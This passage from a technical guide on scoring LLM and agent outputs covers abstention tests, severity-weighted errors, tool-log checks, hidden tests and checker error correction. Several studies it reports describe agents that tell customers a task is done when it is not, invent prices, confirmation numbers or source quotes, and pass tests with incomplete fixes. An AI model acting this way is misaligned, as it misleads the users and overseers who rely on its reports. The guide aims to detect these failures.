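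A high abstention score can also come from a parsing failure. A fourth model wrote its calls in a format the parser could not read, so the parser recorded them as decisions not to call. The model scored 97.5% for abstention and 10.5% for correct calls. Luv Verma excluded it from the comparison.

Abstention rates vary widely between tests. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models declined irrelevant tools 80.2% of the time on average. In *T-Lens* (2026), most models made only 6 to 11 unwanted calls on 203 requests. Llama-3.1-8B made 68, or 33%, compared with 21% in Luv Verma's test. Developers therefore need to measure abstention on the tools and requests their system will handle.

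*Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) uses a good design to test whether a model abstains when no tool fits. Each request appears twice with the same wording, once with ten candidate tools that include a suitable one and once with ten that don't, so a model can't tell from the request alone whether it should abstain. Pairing also exposes a model that always or never calls a tool, since it can get only one of each pair right.

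### Valid orders that a restaurant should refuse

Yin Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, combined several of these components in a test of restaurant ordering. Each of 300 invented requests refers to a seven-item menu, and the model must accept the order, ask for clarification, or reject it as unsafe. *Semantic success* requires the right decision, the exact items and changes, and an exact record of the customer's allergies and diet. *Unsafe acceptance* means accepting an order that the restaurant must not carry out, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. With the schema enforced, the results were:

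| Model | Schema-valid | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

GPT-OSS got nearly a fifth of the orders wrong, but none of its errors was unsafe. Llama and Qwen had fairly similar success rates, but Qwen accepted 43 unsafe orders and Llama accepted 25.

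Gemma's 2.0% score probably understates how well it understood the orders. Leaving out a default size counts as a failure, and Gemma succeeded on only 3% of even the simplest orders, which suggests that it repeatedly departed from the expected record. It correctly decided whether to accept, question or reject an order 61.0% of the time.

But the 41.7% understates the danger, because all the unsafe acceptances were in five of the ten categories, including allergy conflicts and items not on the menu. Gemma unsafely accepted 125 of the 150 orders in those categories (83%). Gemma is a small, old model, and the menu and requests are artificial, so these rates don't predict what would happen in a real restaurant.

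A program with the menu and its allergen list could block the satay order without an answer key by comparing the accepted items with the allergies in the record. It would fail only if the model had also left out the allergy. The program would miss another error in the study, where a customer ordered two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and Qwen put avocado in both. Both bowls are on the menu and safe to eat, so finding the mistake requires an answer key or a careful reading of the request.

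### Weighting errors by their consequences

Reporting unsafe acceptances separately is one way to stop minor errors from hiding serious ones. Another is to give each field a weight $w_i$ and set $e_i$ to 1 if the field is wrong and 0 if it is right:

$$\text{weighted score} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the film record's `are_same_nationality` field has a weight of 4 and the other fields each have a weight of 1, a record marked down only for writing "United States" scores 7/8, and one marked down only for the wrong conclusion scores 4/8. But a weighted average dilutes a serious error in a long record. A record with 199 fields of weight 1 and one critical field of weight 10 scores 95.2% when only the critical field is wrong.

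Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, another LlamaIndex benchmark, address this with a cap. They classify errors in converted documents as critical, major or minor, and class harmless variations as benign. A single critical error, such as changing 1,250 to 1,350, must lower an otherwise perfect page by at least ten points out of 100, however long the page is. Writing 1250 without the comma must cost nothing. The final score is

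$$S = \min(\text{content score},\ 1 - \text{total penalties})$$

With a penalty of 0.10, a page with 199 of 200 values right scores at most 90% if the wrong value is critical. This cap doesn't lower scores that are already below 90%. A page with a content score of 70% stays at 70% despite the same critical error, so the list of detected errors has to accompany the score.

To test the scoring, the researchers made one change at a time to correct pages and measured how far the score fell. Their formatting metric met the target for 96% of critical errors, compared with 5% for the previous version of the benchmark. A large gap was likely, because the researchers had tuned their metrics to these kinds of changes and the older metrics were not built for them. The new scores wrongly penalised at most 3.4% of harmless variations on any suite. These results show that the scores follow the stated policy,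 which the researchers describe as their own expert judgement. A different application may need different severity levels.

Lonkar proposes a stricter rule for deployment, under which critical fields have their own error limit and a system that exceeds it fails, however good its average. The test must also allow for chance. If 300 independent records contain no critical errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, so a limit of 0.5% would require about 600 records with no critical errors. Invoices from a single supplier are not independent, so a sample full of them supports a weaker claim.

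### Components and the failures they catch

The table omits severity weights because they change only the penalty for an error that another component has found. Value accuracy in the table is calculated without the cut-off for structure coverage. Item precision and recall match directors by name. "Sometimes" means that the result depends on the rule, the answer key or what the model wrote.

| Failure | Value accuracy | Item precision and recall | Source search | Cross-field check | Reasoning check | Test cases with no right answer or tool |
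|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice total of 46.50 instead of 64.50 | catches | misses | catches | sometimes | sometimes | misses |
| Ippolito listed as American | catches | misses | misses | sometimes | sometimes | misses |
| Ippolito left out | catches | catches | misses | sometimes | sometimes | misses |
| Third director invented | misses | catches | catches | sometimes | sometimes | misses |
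| "Same nationality" wrongly `true` | catches | misses | misses | catches | catches | misses |
| Currency given for an invoice that states none | sometimes | misses | catches | misses | sometimes | catches |
| Tool call when no tool fits | misses | misses | misses | misses | sometimes | catches |
| "United States" for "American" (not an error) | wrongly rejects | accepts | wrongly rejects | accepts | accepts | – |

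## Scoring components that catch faulty work behind a passing result

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in several steps and calls software tools. Its result can match the expected one even if the work behind it was faulty. An agent might give the right supply voltage for a chip without opening the chip's datasheet, or write a program that passes every test but ignores a requirement that no test covers. Per-field accuracy can't reveal the first fault, because the value is right. Finding such faults requires a record of what the agent did, or a check on something the original test left out.

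*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example of the second fault from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. The agent writes a *patch*, a change to the code, and the project's tests determine whether it passes. One patch to the web framework Django fixes the function `escape()` but omits a necessary change to the code that processes web addresses. It passes because the tests check only the output of `escape()`.

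### A right answer from an unopened datasheet

Ye and Lin (2026) describe the first fault in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*. While choosing models for a service at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values from datasheets, they found that one model, Qwen, gave correct values without calling any tools. The serving software used constrained decoding, applying the answer schema from the first token, which blocked the token that begins a tool call. Because the model couldn't open the datasheet, it filled in the values without reading it and invented source quotes for them.

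After fixing this, Ye and Lin built a benchmark of 25 numerical claims from the datasheets of three electronic components. The agent has tools to open a datasheet, read a section, inspect a page, search the text and extract a table, and the software logs every call. Their detector applies two rules to runs that ended with the right value:

- **Tool bypass:** the agent made no call to navigate the datasheet.
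- **Verification skipped:** the agent navigated the datasheet but never used the text search or the table extractor, the tools it would need for a second look.

Neither rule uses the extracted value. To test the rules, Ye and Lin planted two faults for each claim, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They withheld the navigation tools in one run and the search and table tools in another. In both runs, they set the final value to a correct one.

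| Runs | Number | Flagged by checking the value | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation tools withheld | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Search and table tools withheld | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Ordinary runs with the right value | 207 | 0 | 0 |

The design guaranteed the results in the first two rows. The value was always right, so checking it could not catch a fault, and the detector was certain to catch every fault because the withheld tools were exactly those its rules look for. Ye and Lin acknowledge this. The planted faults confirm that the rules work as written, but not that they would catch other kinds of careless work.

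The absence of false alarms on 207 ordinary runs is more informative. As with the 300 records in the previous section, a count of zero only sets an upper limit on the true rate. For $n$ independent runs, the limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, or 1.4% for 207 runs. But the runs repeated the same 25 claims on three models, and counting each claim once gives a limit of about 11%. The agents also used the search and table tools five times per run on average, while the rule requires only one use, so an agent could check far less thoroughly than usual without triggering it.

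The detector's main weakness is that it can miss an agent that uses the right tools on the wrong document. Ye and Lin tested this by making every tool return text from a different datasheet in one set of runs and nothing in another. In 100 runs with Claude and GPT-5.1, the agents nearly always declined to answer, and the eight answers they gave were all wrong. Six came from the wrong datasheet, including one in which Claude copied a row about a motor driver as the operating temperature of a light sensor. The agents had called their tools, so the log looked normal.

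A quote check like those in the section on schemas would have flagged all six, but it also rejects correct answers with paraphrased quotes. Four of the six quotes paraphrased the wrong datasheet rather than copying it word for word.

There is little evidence yet from real use. The live service had logged 14 jobs that could have triggered a flag, and none did. It also uses a different set of rules, which doesn't include the one for skipped verification. A person, rather than a rule, found the original Qwen failure by reading a log.

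### What the agent says it did

When a task requires a change, such as issuing a refund, a program can check whether the change happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that told customers a task was complete when the database showed otherwise. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, such claims accounted for 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the customer's check may not explain the whole gap.

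An LLM judge that reads only the conversation is a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani measured how often a judge ranked a false claim of success as more suspicious than a true one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best of five judges reached only 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled the judges. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks, though it had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same benchmark.

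Advani also reports a score of 0.54 for judges on a second benchmark, but this is weak evidence about whether they can recognise failure. The comparison is between false claims of success and honest admissions of failure. The agent had failed in both groups, so a judge that recognised every failure would still score about 0.5.

The database can also end up correct even though the agent broke a rule along the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 judge whether agents on an earlier version of the benchmark met six conditions. The agent had to follow the company's policy, describe that policy correctly, do what it said it had done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. If it failed any of these, the task no longer counted as a success.

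| Retail tasks | Success by final state | Success with all six conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Mistral drops from second to third. It often invented prices and confirmation numbers, which leave no trace in the final state.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had cancelled and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them. Some of the other cases involved differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". They did not report a similar check of the successes that the judge did not cancel, so the number of missed violations is unknown. This matters most for GPT-5, which judged its own work. The all-or-nothing rule also penalizes a misquoted policy as much as a forbidden refund, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

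### Five runs, one wrong fix

Running an agent several times and comparing the results is an appealing check because it needs no answer key. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with five runs per task. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but only 44% of its patches passed the tests. On 19 tasks, all five of its patches failed.

If each run had failed independently at GPT-5's overall rate of 56%, all five would have failed on only about 3 of the 50 tasks (0.56⁵ is 5.5%). Instead, the failures were concentrated on particular tasks, where a majority vote among the five runs would always have chosen a wrong patch. Llama 4 had 33 such tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 4.

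Mehta concludes that the agents repeatedly arrive at the same wrong fix. Failed patches for the same task did resemble one another much more than patches for different tasks, but some resemblance is inevitable when patches address the same bug. The resemblance also doesn't distinguish wrong patches from right ones, since GPT-5's patches had a text similarity of 0.27 on the 19 failed tasks and 0.29 over all 50, apparently on the same scale. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a patch is right.

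A second model may not help much either. The overlap Mehta reports implies that Llama 4 failed all five runs on about 17 of the 19 tasks where GPT-5 did the same. Every model failed every run on eight of the 50 tasks, although defective tests may explain some of those failures.

Disagreement is more useful, since it shows that at least some of the runs went wrong and that a person should check them. Mehta also tried to prevent the errors with prompts, but the effects on GPT-5's success rate were too small to matter. Asking it to explain the bug before editing raised the rate from 44.4% to 46.0%, and asking it to write a failing test first lowered it to 44.0%.

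### Measuring before claiming completion

An agent's own check is much more useful when it has to look at a measurement. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, had four models write code for mechanical parts, such as a plate with four holes. Software then measured each part and compared it with the specification. The study compared three designs, with 156 attempts each:

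| | One attempt, no measurements | Must see measurements before claiming completion | Separate planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parts | 64.1% | 77.6% | 61.5% |
| Silent failures | 14.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Attempts claimed as complete | 98.1% | 80.8% | 57.1% |
| Claims that were right | 64.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Average tokens | 946 | 4,370 | 5,066 |

Without measurements, agents claimed success almost every time. About a third of those claims were wrong, but many of these failures were detectable because the code produced no valid part.

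In the second design, the agent received the part's dimensions but not the targets or a verdict, so it still had to compare the numbers with the specification. To test whether the measurements alone explained the improvement, Rodrigues and colleagues gave agents the same measurements but let them claim completion for code they had changed and not yet measured. Only 68% of claims were then right, compared with 96% under the stricter rule. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, though this difference could be due to chance. A developer who gives an agent a measuring tool should therefore also require it to measure the final version.

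The separate checker, which was the same model in a different role, did no better than the agent that measured its own work. It also used more tokens and withheld 11 correct parts.

An agent can find a fault by measuring and still not act on it. One agent noted that the hole through a bushing was only half the required length, then declared the part done. Measurement also can't reveal an error in a property that nobody measures. When Rodrigues and colleagues tightened their own checks and regraded 519 attempts, they found 17 silent failures that the first version had accepted. Only the new checks caught, for example, that the holes in an 8 mm thick plate were 5 mm deep instead of going all the way through.

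### Hidden tests and security scans

For code, the equivalent of a tighter measurement is a *hidden test*, which the agent cannot see while it works. *SWE-ABS* (2026) creates such tests in two stages. It first finds code that a patch affects but the existing tests never run, and writes tests for it. It then plants faults by generating plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes new tests to reject them. These planted faults are more informative than withheld tools because the current check accepts them.

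According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such methods, the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct. Before the main evaluation, the researchers found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and they revised or removed those tests.

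Security requirements are especially easy to omit, because ordinary tests check that a program does what it should with normal input. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs written by the model Kimi-2.6 to reassemble network messages from fragments. The specification had a rule about overlapping fragments, but none of the programs contained any reference to overlap. All three still passed the full public test suite, which checked for correct reassembly and never required a program to refuse a message. Most of the attacks the researchers tried on the programs succeeded.

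A security scan can find some of these faults without a test for each one. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on programming tasks with known security problems. They checked the code that parsed and passed the available tests with a standard scanner and a risk score, which rises when, for example, user input appears in the same patch as a command that could run it. The two methods flagged 252 patches, and human reviewers confirmed that 170 were insecure. In one case, the agent had added a length limit and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place.

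About a third of the flags were therefore false alarms. Nobody reviewed the patches without a flag, so the 170 are a minimum. A scanner that looks for dangerous code is also likely to overlook a missing safeguard, such as the overlap check. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, so the failure rate doesn't apply to current agents.

Bai and colleagues also report that the reviewer agents in some of the systems failed to stop these faults. But the study traced only faults that were still present at the end, so the 170 exclude any that a reviewer caught and fixed. The result therefore doesn't show how often reviewers succeed.

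*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) shows how to check that a security test measures what it should. The researchers ran each set of tests on three versions of a program. The version without the feature had to fail, the insecure version had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the secure version had to pass both. Five engineers then revised security tests that would have rejected other secure solutions.

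The order of these checks matters because fixing one kind of fault can cause another. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), a fresh agent audits a program for security only after it has met its specification, and any repaired program goes through the specification check again. Changes that help a program pass its tests can also weaken its security. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, attacks on web programs written by MiniMax-2.5 succeeded 25% of the time when the agent had no tests, and 42% when it had tests and its programs passed them all. The last security scan should therefore cover the final version of the code.

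### Reading the whole run

Some faults are visible only in a *trajectory*, the full record of an agent's actions and the responses it received. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) review trajectories to find *unearned passes*, runs that received full credit without showing the ability the task was meant to test.

A program first scans the trajectory for warning signs. An LLM judge then reads the trajectory, the submitted work, and the test results, and accepts the pass as legitimate unless it finds evidence otherwise. A second judge challenges that verdict, looking for a violation if the first judge accepted the pass and testing the evidence if the first rejected it. When the two disagree, a different model decides. This process changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

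An unearned pass isn't always deliberate. In one run, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing file named in the rubric, which is a minor departure from the instructions. In another, an agent claimed that an artwork was number 17 on a published list, although the page it had fetched contained only the introduction. A source-support check could also catch this made-up fact.

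Two of the researchers labelled 39 trajectories by hand and agreed on 31. The judges matched all 31, but by the formula above, this is compatible with an error rate of up to 9%. The comparison also leaves out the eight trajectories the researchers disagreed on, which are probably the hardest to judge.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reviews trajectories without a judge. It combines at least five successful runs of a task into a map of known good routes, then scores another run by how closely it follows those routes and how orderly its progress is. Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) scored so low that Sahoo and colleagues call them "Lucky Passes".

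The 122 runs are not an estimate of how many passing patches were wrong. In 42 of them, the agent reached a working patch by repeated trial and error, which is inefficient but may not harm the code. More worrying are the 41 runs, 3.6% of all passing runs, in which the agent made only part of the fix and passed because of gaps in the tests.

### Do process rules punish good work?

In another 15 of the 122 runs, the agent had found a different valid solution. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that requiring a particular sequence of tool calls is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not expect. It says that grading the result is often better. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks.

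The objection is strong against rules that prescribe a particular method, but much weaker against rules that require a step every valid method includes. An agent can read a datasheet in many ways, but it has to open the datasheet to extract a value from it. In the same guide, Anthropic's example for a refund task requires a call that verifies the customer's identity. That step is part of the task because a refund to the wrong person is a failure even if the amount is right.

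Of Ye and Lin's two rules, only the tool-bypass rule requires a necessary step. The other would flag an agent that carefully read the right page twice without using the search or table tool. No agent did this in the 207 ordinary runs, but another model might.

Grading only the result can also reject valid solutions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on τ²-bench, which mainly grades the final state, because it found a solution the designers had not foreseen. Anthropic considers that solution better for the customer. Hidden tests can reject valid alternatives too, as the 53 revised tasks in *SWE-ABS* show.

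A developer can test any rule on several correct solutions that use different methods. If the rule rejects one, it probably requires a particular method. A rule can block a result automatically if it checks for a step that law, policy or safety requires. For other warning signs, Ye and Lin recommend only sending the run to a person for review, which limits the harm from a false alarm.

### An order for adding components

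It makes sense to start with checks that need no extra model calls, then add more expensive ones for the failures they miss. The order below is a starting point, but a program that handles untrusted input may need the security scan first.

| Component | Failure it covers | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the final state | The agent claims a change that never happened | One query | A forbidden step that leaves the right final state |
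| 2. Check the tool log for required steps | The agent skipped a necessary step | Logging and a few rules | The right step on the wrong document |
| 3. Check that the returned text names the right item and contains the quote | The agent used the wrong document | Text comparison, and review of paraphrased quotes | A misreading of the right document |
| 4. Require measurements or test results for the final version | The agent claims completion too early | 4.6 times the tokens in the mechanical-parts study | Properties that nobody measures |
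| 5. Scan code for security faults and add hidden tests for each stated requirement | The code is unsafe or omits a requirement | Writing tests and reviewing false alarms | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| 6. Have an LLM judge review the trajectory | The agent broke a policy or made unsupported claims | Two or three judge calls on a long record | Violations that the judge overlooks |
| 7. Repeat the run | The result varies by chance | The full cost of every extra run | An error that the agent makes every time |

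Repeated runs come last because five runs cost five times as much as one and still miss errors that an agent makes consistently. They are worth adding earlier if runs are cheap and results are known to vary.

Before keeping a component, a developer should run it on results that all the earlier ones accepted and count the new faults it finds. Planted faults help if someone other than the author of the rules chooses them. For a datasheet agent, they could include an outdated edition of the right datasheet, the datasheet of a similar part, and a value from the wrong row of the correct table. The first two test whether component 3 compares enough detail to distinguish similar documents. The wrong-row value would pass components 1 to 3, and catching it would require an answer key or a second reading of the table.

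## Measuring the checker's own errors and correcting the score

A pass rate reflects both the model's mistakes and the checker's. To separate them, a developer must audit the checker by comparing some of its verdicts with trusted ones. Planted faults show whether a check works as written, but not how often it errs on real outputs, so they are only a start. A full audit starts with responses whose correct verdict is obvious, continues with hand-labelling, and ends with a corrected score and its margin of error.

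### Responses with an obvious verdict

The first test needs no labelling because it uses responses whose expected scores are already known. Empty responses should score zero unless some correct answers are blank, and random answers to four-option questions should score about 25%. The answer key, written in the required format, should score 100%, and so should correct answers worded in other ways. If the key scores only 96%, the parser, the matching rule or the tests are rejecting correct answers to 4% of the questions. If empty responses score 10%, the checker may be giving credit for missing fields or treating a crashed test as a pass.

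A checker that accepts every reference solution can still misjudge other responses. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, looked for such errors in three benchmarks of simulated robots. Each task has a hand-written rule that determines from the simulation's state whether the robot succeeded. An expert demonstration tests that rule on only one way of doing the task.

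The researchers had an LLM agent compare each instruction with the checker's code and propose situations that the checker might misjudge. The agent then wrote a program to create each situation in the simulator. A second model, which could not see the code, looked at pictures of the result and decided whether the robot had carried out the instruction.

The agent proposed 568 situations for 142 tasks, and the checker gave the predicted verdict in 183. The second model rejected about two-thirds of those. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 61 defects, of which 40 caused false passes and 21 caused false fails. (Their paper uses "silent failure" for a false fail.) Two people confirmed all 61.

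One checker accepted a bottle as shaken when the robot had only lifted it 3 cm. Another accepted a computer mouse as placed on a stand while the gripper still held it 21 cm above the stand, because the checker checked the command to open the gripper instead of the position of its fingers. A third rejected an attempt in which the robot had picked up two bottles as instructed, because the bottles were not at the centre of the table.

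Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and confirmed that the new versions still accepted 1,233 expert runs. When they rescored existing robot models, the verdict changed on up to 9.1% of a model's runs.

### Why an audit must include passes

The checker accepts silent failures, so a reviewer who reads only rejected outputs will never find one, no matter how many they read. The reviewer can find false fails, and each correction raises the score.

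According to the website Useful Machines, OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified examined 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That percentage doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, and an audit focused on failures provides little evidence about how often wrong solutions pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

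For *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blogger used Claude to audit 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found many tests that were too lenient. In one task, users had to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. Another task's tests required a known bug, so a correct program would fail. The blogger could find both kinds of fault because the tasks were chosen at random.

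Reading failures is still worthwhile, since it can show that a low score is the checker's fault. Shanto and Ramanan (2026), in *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, tested agents that help people obtain cryptographic proofs about medical statistics. Their grader compared each reply with the output of the agent's tools. In one setup, it gave the model Qwen 3 32B 83.8% for faithfulness and flagged 47 replies. The researchers read all 47 and found no false claim of success:

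| What the reply did | Replies |
|---|---|
| Correctly reported an error, but used the word "submitted" | 32 |
| Recovered after an error and gave the right result | 8 |
| Repeated a stored status | 4 |
| Left out the job number | 3 |

The grader compared each reply with only the first tool's output and did not handle negation. Qwen scored 100% with a corrected grader. The original scores would have ranked Qwen below two other models, at 93.8% and 94.7%.

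The corrected grader agreed with hand labels on 150 of 151 replies, but the original grader had flagged all 151. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often either grader accepts a bad reply. The corrected grader also accepted the four replies in which the agent presented a stored status as current after a live check failed.

The seven worst replies were outside that group. In each, an agent called no tool but claimed to have downloaded a proof or resubmitted a job. The faithfulness grader skipped replies with no tool call, and a separate keyword check accepted five of the seven because they contained words such as "download" and "proof". Shanto and Ramanan found all seven by searching the logs of every run.

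### From hand labels to error rates

Suppose a checker accepts 800 of 1,000 outputs and rejects 200. An auditor picks 100 from each pile at random, mixes them, and labels them without seeing the checker's verdicts.

| | Labelled right | Labelled wrong | Outputs that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accepted | 91 | 9 | 8 |
| 100 rejected | 19 | 81 | 2 |

Scaling up gives 766 right outputs (91 × 8 + 19 × 2) and 234 wrong ones. *Sensitivity*, the share of right outputs that the checker accepts, is 728 of 766, or 95%. *Specificity*, the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, is 162 of 234, or 69%. In the notation of the first section, sensitivity is $1-\rho^-$ and specificity is $1-\rho^+$.

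The weights are essential. Without them, the same labels give a sensitivity of 91/110 (83%) and a specificity of 81/90 (90%), and the correction below would produce a score of 96% instead of 77%.

*Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) audited this kind of sample, with 101 questions that an automatic rule had flagged, 99 that it had not, and weights fixed in advance. One reviewer judged that 47 questions had more than one right answer, while the other judged that 31 did and left 25 unresolved. The estimated error rates would therefore depend on which reviewer's labels the auditor used.

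### Deriving the corrected score

For the outputs in the example, the labels already give the answer, 76.6%. A formula is useful when a developer wants to apply the measured error rates to a new batch without labelling it.

Let $\theta$ be the true share of right outputs and $p$ the share that the checker accepts. The accepted outputs consist of right ones that it correctly accepts and wrong ones that it fails to reject:

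$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\theta)$$

Collecting the terms with $\theta$ gives

$$p = \theta\,(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) + 1 - \text{specificity}$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the same derivation in medical terms, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges.

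If a checker with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 accepts 80% of outputs, the true share of correct outputs is 0.50/0.65, or 76.9%. The checker would accept 30% of outputs if all were wrong and 95% if all were right. The observed 80% is 50 points above the bottom of that 65-point range.

The correction is only 3 points because the checker's larger errors partly cancel. In a batch of 1,000, about 231 outputs are wrong and the checker accepts 30% of them, or 69, so about 8.7% of the 800 passes are false. The checker also rejects 38 correct outputs.

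If false passes and false fails are equal in number, the score needs no correction. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), a GPT model that graded about 1,000 short answers made 77 false passes and 77 false fails. Its overall pass rate was exactly right, although 154 verdicts were wrong. The formula corrects a total but can't identify which outputs the checker misjudged, so a company that acts on each output still has all 69 silent failures in its database.

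### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the checker separates right from wrong. Statisticians call it *Youden's J*. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the observed rate. The true rate in each of these invented cases is 60%:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Observed rate | Effect of a 2-point change in the observed rate |
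|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 69% | 3.1 points |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 58% | 6.7 points |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 53% | 40 points |

When J = 0, the checker accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so its verdicts give no information about correctness and the formula divides by zero.

Too few labels make the corrected score unreliable, even with a good checker. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

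A more common danger is that the checker's error rates were measured on different material from the outputs being scored. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) corrected 35 accuracy figures for LLM judges, and 30 came out above 100%. The error rates came from a full test set, but most of the figures were for easier subsets, where the judges made fewer mistakes. In 28 of the 30 cases, the whole 95% interval was above 100%, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the results.

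An impossible result at least warns the developer. The robot study contains a case that would give no warning. Treating the repaired checkers as correct, these are the error rates that its published figures imply for the original checkers:

| Robot model | Original score | Repaired score | Share of passes that were false | Specificity of the original checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 69% |
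| X-VLA | 64.9% | 61.6% | 6.2% | 90% |
| π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% | 92% |

The checkers and tasks are the same in every row, but the specificity ranges from 69% to 92% because the models fail in different ways. On a bell-pressing task, X-VLA often stopped above the bell without touching it, and its score fell from 95% to 20% after the repair. LingBot-VA kept all its successes on that task. Correcting LingBot-VA's score with the checkers' error rates measured on π0.5 would have raised it to about 95%, when it should have gone down.

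*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore distinguishes the Rogan–Gladen method, which can reuse labels across models if the judge's error rates stay the same, from a method called PPI++, which needs labels for each model. PPI++ starts from the share of right outputs in a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it for how typical that sample was:

$$\theta = \text{labelled rate} + \lambda\,(\text{checker's rate on all outputs} - \text{checker's rate on the sample})$$

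The factor $\lambda$ controls the size of the adjustment and is chosen to reduce random error. Suppose that people mark 75% of a sample as right, while the checker accepts 78% of the same sample and 80% of all outputs. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 75% + (80% − 78%) = 77%. A weak checker makes this formula less useful but not unstable, because the formula doesn't divide by a number that could be close to zero.

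### How wide the margin of error should be

A corrected score is uncertain because the observed rate, the sensitivity and the specificity all come from samples. Suppose the checker accepted 80% of 1,000 new outputs and, in a separate set used to measure its error rates, accepted 190 of 200 right outputs and rejected 70 of 100 wrong ones.

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
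| No correction | 80.0% | 77.5–82.5% |
| Correction, treating the error rates as exact | 76.9% | 73.1–80.7% |
| Correction, with all three sources of uncertainty | 76.9% | 70.8–83.0% |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but that interval does not contain the true rate. Many standard interval methods correspond to the second row. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that three of the four methods it considers assume known error rates. The fourth, by Rogan and Gladen, allows for uncertainty in those rates but performs poorly.

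Simulation is a practical alternative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar comments. The classifier correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew a new random sample of the papers, drew new error rates from the range consistent with those counts, and applied the correction formula. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. They resampled whole papers rather than individual pairs because comments on the same paper are not independent.

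An audit that finds no errors only sets an upper limit on the error rate, as with the 207 agent runs in the previous section. If an audit of 100 randomly chosen passes finds no errors, nearly 3% of all passes could still be false, at 95% confidence. For $n$ audited passes with no errors, the limit is about $3/n$.

| Random passes checked, no errors found | False share that is still possible |
|---|---|
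| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

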